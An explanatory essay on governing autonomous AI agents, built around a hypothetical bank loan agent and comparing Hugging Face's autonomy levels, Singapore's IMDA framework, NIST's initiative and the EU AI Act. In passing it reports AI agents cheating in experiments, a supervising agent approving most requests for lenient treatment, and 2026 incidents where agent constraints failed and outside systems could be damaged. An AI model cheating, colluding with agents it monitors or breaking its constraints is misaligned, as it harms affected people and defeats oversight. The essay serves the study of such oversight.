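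Part of the disagreement is about whether an agent must resemble people to be predictable. A calculator is predictable without calculating as people do. The reasoning models that nearly always chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff are also easy to predict for anyone who knows that rule. Liu and colleagues found that people expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a rational agent might surprise its users less than a typically human one. The position effects in the mock shop are a better argument for resemblance, because a customer would not guess that an agent favours a particular column of the page.

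Sharing human norms is different from imitating human behaviour, because people don't always do what they should. An agent trained to imitate how people file their taxes would learn some of their evasion along with their honesty. Someone who wants an honest agent should therefore train it to follow the norm, even if that makes it less like the average taxpayer.

How closely an agent should imitate people depends on the task. A simulated patient needs a real patient's forgetfulness and confusion, but an agent that fills in a tax return does not. A self-driving car should react faster than a person, but it should slow down and give way as other drivers expect, because they have to anticipate what it will do.

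Employers want every recruiter to be as accurate as possible, but applicants benefit when recruiters disagree, because the next recruiter is then less likely to repeat a mistake. Agents that all imitated the average recruiter would not preserve this benefit. They would have to differ from one another as recruiters do.

Developers can at least partly control how human-like a model is. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on human behaviour made a model more human-like, while training the same model on people's preferences among answers could make it less so. It recommends deciding deliberately how human-like a model should be. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that human-likeness has several aspects, which can conflict. A developer could therefore give a car human manners without human reaction times, but would have to test the two separately.

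## What deployment frameworks require

People who write rules for agents mostly worry more about how much an agent may do without a person involved than about how closely it resembles one. For example, a bank might want an agent to screen loan applications. The agent would read each application, check the income documents, order a credit report, and either recommend or make a decision. Existing proposals differ in what they would require of the bank and in whether anyone could enforce those requirements.

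### Five levels of control

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as they give an agent more control. They rank systems by what the model controls. The last column applies their levels to the bank.

| Level | What the model controls | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing, since the program only displays its output | Summarises an application for a loan officer |
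| Router | Which of a few fixed paths the program takes | Sends the application for quick or full review |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Picks a credit check and fills in the details |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Orders checks until it is ready to accept or reject |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs its own scoring program |

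Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and research on agents, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They argue that LLMs make mistakes and give inconsistent answers at every level, and that a mistake can spread further when the LLM controls more. An LLM that misstates an applicant's income in a summary may mislead one loan officer, but a multi-step agent that makes the same mistake could order the wrong checks and then reject the applicant.

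Giving an agent more access adds to the risk. An agent that can make purchases from a bank account can also empty it, and individually harmless actions may do damage in combination. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code could open a security hole that no developer foresaw. People may also be slow to notice a problem, because they tend to trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong.

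Some benefits, such as the range of help an agent can give, also grow with autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in giving up human control altogether, and conclude that developers should stop short of the fifth level. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary has no second source of information to compare it with.

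Supporters of full autonomy argue that it would help scientists understand human intelligence, that strong AI could make up for human error, and that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. This is reasonable as a precaution, but they don't estimate how much human control would reduce the benefits, or count actual harms at each level of autonomy. Their review gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but weaker reasons to draw the line at one particular level.

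It is also unclear which agents count as fully autonomous. Their table defines a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and runs new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Elsewhere they add "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment. The second definition is more sensible, but it makes an agent's level depend on whether its constraints hold, and some constraints failed in the 2026 security incidents.

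The scale also measures a model's control over the program, which can differ from its influence over the result. A model that only displays a credit score is at the lowest level, even if the bank follows the score every time. So is a simulated survey respondent, though a company might cancel a product because of its answers.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue that an assistant should balance the interests of its user, its developer and society, and that it is misaligned if it unduly favours one at another's expense. In the loan example, the bank is the user, and the applicant is a member of society who is affected by the agent but doesn't use it. An agent with very little autonomy could follow all the bank's instructions and still treat applicants unfairly.

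### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is much more detailed about what an organisation should do. IMDA launched it in January and updated it in May and June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

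IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that may read loan files but not change them has a small action-space, however freely it plans its work. For autonomy, IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, based on a scheme published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- A person reviews and approves every action.
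- The person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or after failures.
- The agent works without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

How much human oversight an agent needs depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. A loan rejection is high-stakes and only partly reversible, since the bank can reconsider the application but the applicant may already have lost the house.

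One of IMDA's case studies resembles the loan example. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents, and to draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents don't make credit decisions, and designated staff check and approve each memo.

Dayos, a software company, divides its agent's work more finely. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A bank could similarly let its agent request a missing payslip, require approval for the agent's lending recommendations,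 and bar it from changing lending limits.

IMDA prefers building limits into the system over writing them in the prompt, because the agent may ignore prompt instructions. If the agent shouldn't use applicants' medical records, the bank should block its access to them. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, goes further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that fixes which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits.

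Human approval helps only if the reviewers pay attention. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, and suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. The overrule rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose loan officers overrule 10 of 1,000 recommendations. They may have caught every mistake if the agent made only 10, but they missed at least 40 if it made 50. The bank could learn more by adding test applications for which the agent's recommendation is known to be wrong. If officers caught 12 of 20, the bank could estimate that they miss about four in ten errors of that kind.

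### The American initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. The initiative places no obligations on the bank. It consists of voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity.

The work on identity could still help establish who is responsible for a mistake. If every agent had a verifiable identity and a record of who had authorised it, an investigator could find out which agent ordered a credit report and on whose behalf. These records would not show whether the decision was fair. To find that out, a rejected applicant in the United States has to rely on older lending law, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination and entitles applicants to a statement of reasons.

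### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates systems largely by their purpose. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists credit among the high-risk uses. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change this classification. A bank therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules just by having an officer sign every decision. On this point the Act is stricter than Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which puts a model that only displays a score at the lowest level.

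But the high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for systems like the loan agent from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The table compares IMDA's recommendations with the postponed EU rules for an application that the agent wants to reject.

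| | Singapore (voluntary) | EU high-risk rules (from 2 December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A person, if the bank treats rejection as high-stakes | No required approver, but trained staff must be able to overrule the agent |
| What to test | The whole task, compliance with procedures, use of tools, response to errors | Accuracy, robustness and performance for the intended purpose |
| What to log | The agent's actions and decisions, with priority for high-risk ones | Events during operation, recorded automatically |
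| What to tell the applicant | That an agent is involved, what it may do, how it uses data and whom to contact | That the bank uses a high-risk system and, on request, the main elements of the decision |
| Who answers for harm | The bank, which should settle its suppliers' duties by contract | The supplier and the bank, each for its own duties |

The Act enforces these duties with fines but leaves compensation for a wrongly rejected applicant to other laws. The supplier will also have to keep monitoring the agent after release. The amendments kept this duty, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

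If the bank adapts a general-purpose agent, it may count as the provider of a new high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original developer normally has to help by providing information, but not if it expressly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A developer could therefore avoid this duty with a line in its terms of use, and the bank would have to prove the safety of an agent it can't fully inspect. In such cases, IMDA advises restricting what the agent may do or choosing a different one.

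Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* reports that the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, and that the duty doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with another machine. A loan agent that chats with applicants would therefore have to identify itself as AI, but one that only reads their forms probably wouldn't, even though it may have more influence on the decision.

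EU data protection law partly fills this gap with safeguards for fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. So a bank can't count on a token human signature to avoid the safeguards.

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that they can qualify as AI systems, although the law doesn't define "AI agent". The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary. In Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, points mainly to the rules for general-purpose AI, which bind the developers of the underlying models.

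The first major test of those rules may come from the 2026 security incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, an agent could damage outside systems during a test without the company breaching the Act, while the same behaviour after release might lead to a fine.

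### Simulated applicants

All these frameworks mainly cover agents that act for someone. If the bank tested a new application form on simulated applicants, the simulation would not make decisions about real people, so the EU's rules for credit decisions would probably not apply. The bank could still design a form that real applicants misunderstand.

Simulated applicants could also weaken the tests of the loan agent itself. IMDA recommends varied test data and realistic conditions, and simulated applicants can supply them cheaply. But like the simulated patients described earlier, they may be clearer and better organised than real people, who might send a blurred photograph of half a payslip. The bank should also test the agent on real applications, with personal details protected, before relying on it.

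### Evidence about how the agent decides

Two loan agents could approve the same share of applicants and have the same default rate, even though one relies on income and debts and the other largely on postcodes. Cherep and colleagues want companies to test for such differences before release. They call ordinary credit-risk models static because they turn an input into an output in one step, and a person decides what to do with that output. A loan agent chooses which documents to open and when to stop looking, so its sequence of actions also needs testing.

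To run such a test, the bank could submit 500 applications to each agent twice, changing only the postcode. Suppose the first agent changes its decision in 5 cases and the second in 60. Because LLM agents can answer the same prompt differently, the bank would also submit the applications twice unchanged. If about 5 of each agent's decisions changed anyway, randomness would explain the first agent's result, but the second agent's would suggest that it uses postcodes. The bank should also change something that ought to matter, such as income, because an agent that rejected everyone would pass the postcode test.

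Researchers can already test agents on live websites with a tool that Cherep and colleagues describe. It intercepts web pages and changes details before the agent sees them. In a shopping test, leading agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges (small changes in how a page presents the options).

None of the frameworks compared here clearly requires this kind of evidence. Singapore's comes closest. IMDA recommends testing the agent's whole workflow, including its reasoning and use of tools, and repeating tests with small changes to the input. In one trial it describes, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. The logs showed that the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes worked on the assumption that it had to include all the information it had, which helped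 the testers see what to correct. But a bank could run all the recommended tests without finding out whether postcodes affect its decisions.

The EU's right to an explanation is not a substitute, because it applies only after a decision and because, as IMDA also warns, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached that decision.

Lending is a good case for requiring behavioural tests, because a bank learns little from results alone. It may wait years to find out whether borrowers repay, and it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An agent could reject reliable applicants from one district indefinitely without raising the bank's losses.

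Cherep and colleagues accept that ordinary performance tests are enough when the score captures everything that matters. They also say researchers still need better automated tools to work out an agent's strategy from its actions. A legal duty to identify an agent's "decision strategy" would therefore be hard to meet or enforce today. A duty to submit matched applications and report how many decisions changed would be much easier to check, though the tests would detect only the influences that someone thought to test.

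### Whether the safeguards work

These frameworks rest more on plausible reasoning than on measured reductions in harm. In the case studies they contributed to IMDA's framework, companies describe what they did and sometimes what they saved. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Cyber Sierra, which automates security questionnaires, reports cutting a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company compares harmful mistakes with and without its safeguards, and both sell this kind of software.

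The evidence on individual measures is mixed. In the cheating experiments, an explicit ban in the user's instructions was the most effective safeguard, although IMDA generally considers prompts less reliable than built-in limits. IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but in Anthropic's shop the supervising agent approved most requests for lenient treatment. Such arrangements are also generally vulnerable to errors that the agents share.

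A large bank could measure the effect of human approval directly. It would send a random sample of applications to an officer for approval and let the agent decide the rest on its own. Auditors would then check the decisions without knowing which ones had gone to an officer. If approval cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, the bank would need about 1,500 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To protect applicants during the trial, the bank could hold back the agent's rejections until the auditors had checked them.

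GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, came close to such a comparison when it introduced coding agents in stages. It began with its own staff and low-risk systems and did not let the agents connect to outside tools, which limited the damage early mistakes could do. But the later stages change several things at once, as the second phase of Anthropic's shop did, so GovTech can't tell from them which safeguard worked.

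### The case against heavy rules

Human review takes a lot of staff time. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, or the full-time work of 11 people. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that constant requests for approval tire reviewers. Requiring more approvals could therefore make each review less careful. GovTech later let its coding agents run some commands without approval inside a protected environment, partly to reduce the burden on reviewers.

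If an agent makes fewer mistakes than loan officers do, every month that the bank has to wait to use it also harms applicants. Nobody can know whether it does before testing it, which is a reason to allow limited trials but not to skip the tests.

Companies may also struggle to work out what a rule requires. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. In the amending law, the Council of the European Union also lists overlapping rules and inconsistent interpretations as problems to avoid. Large banks can pay lawyers to deal with such uncertainty more easily than small lenders can.

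These are good reasons to make duties precise and to delay those that nobody yet knows how to meet, but weaker reasons to delay everything. "Meaningful oversight" is hard to audit, but a bank doesn't need to wait for a European standard to count how many planted errors its officers catch. The postponement also has the drawback that banks can use loan agents without the high-risk duties for 16 months longer than planned.

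Rules are most useful where the bank has little reason of its own to be careful. A bad loan costs the bank money, so it will probably watch its agent's approvals closely. A wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant, who may never find out that the agent misread a payslip. If the agent rejected 30% of the 10,000 applications, reviewing only those would take 500 hours a month, the work of between three and four people instead of 11. Approvals would still need some checks, because a borrower who can't afford the repayments is harmed too.
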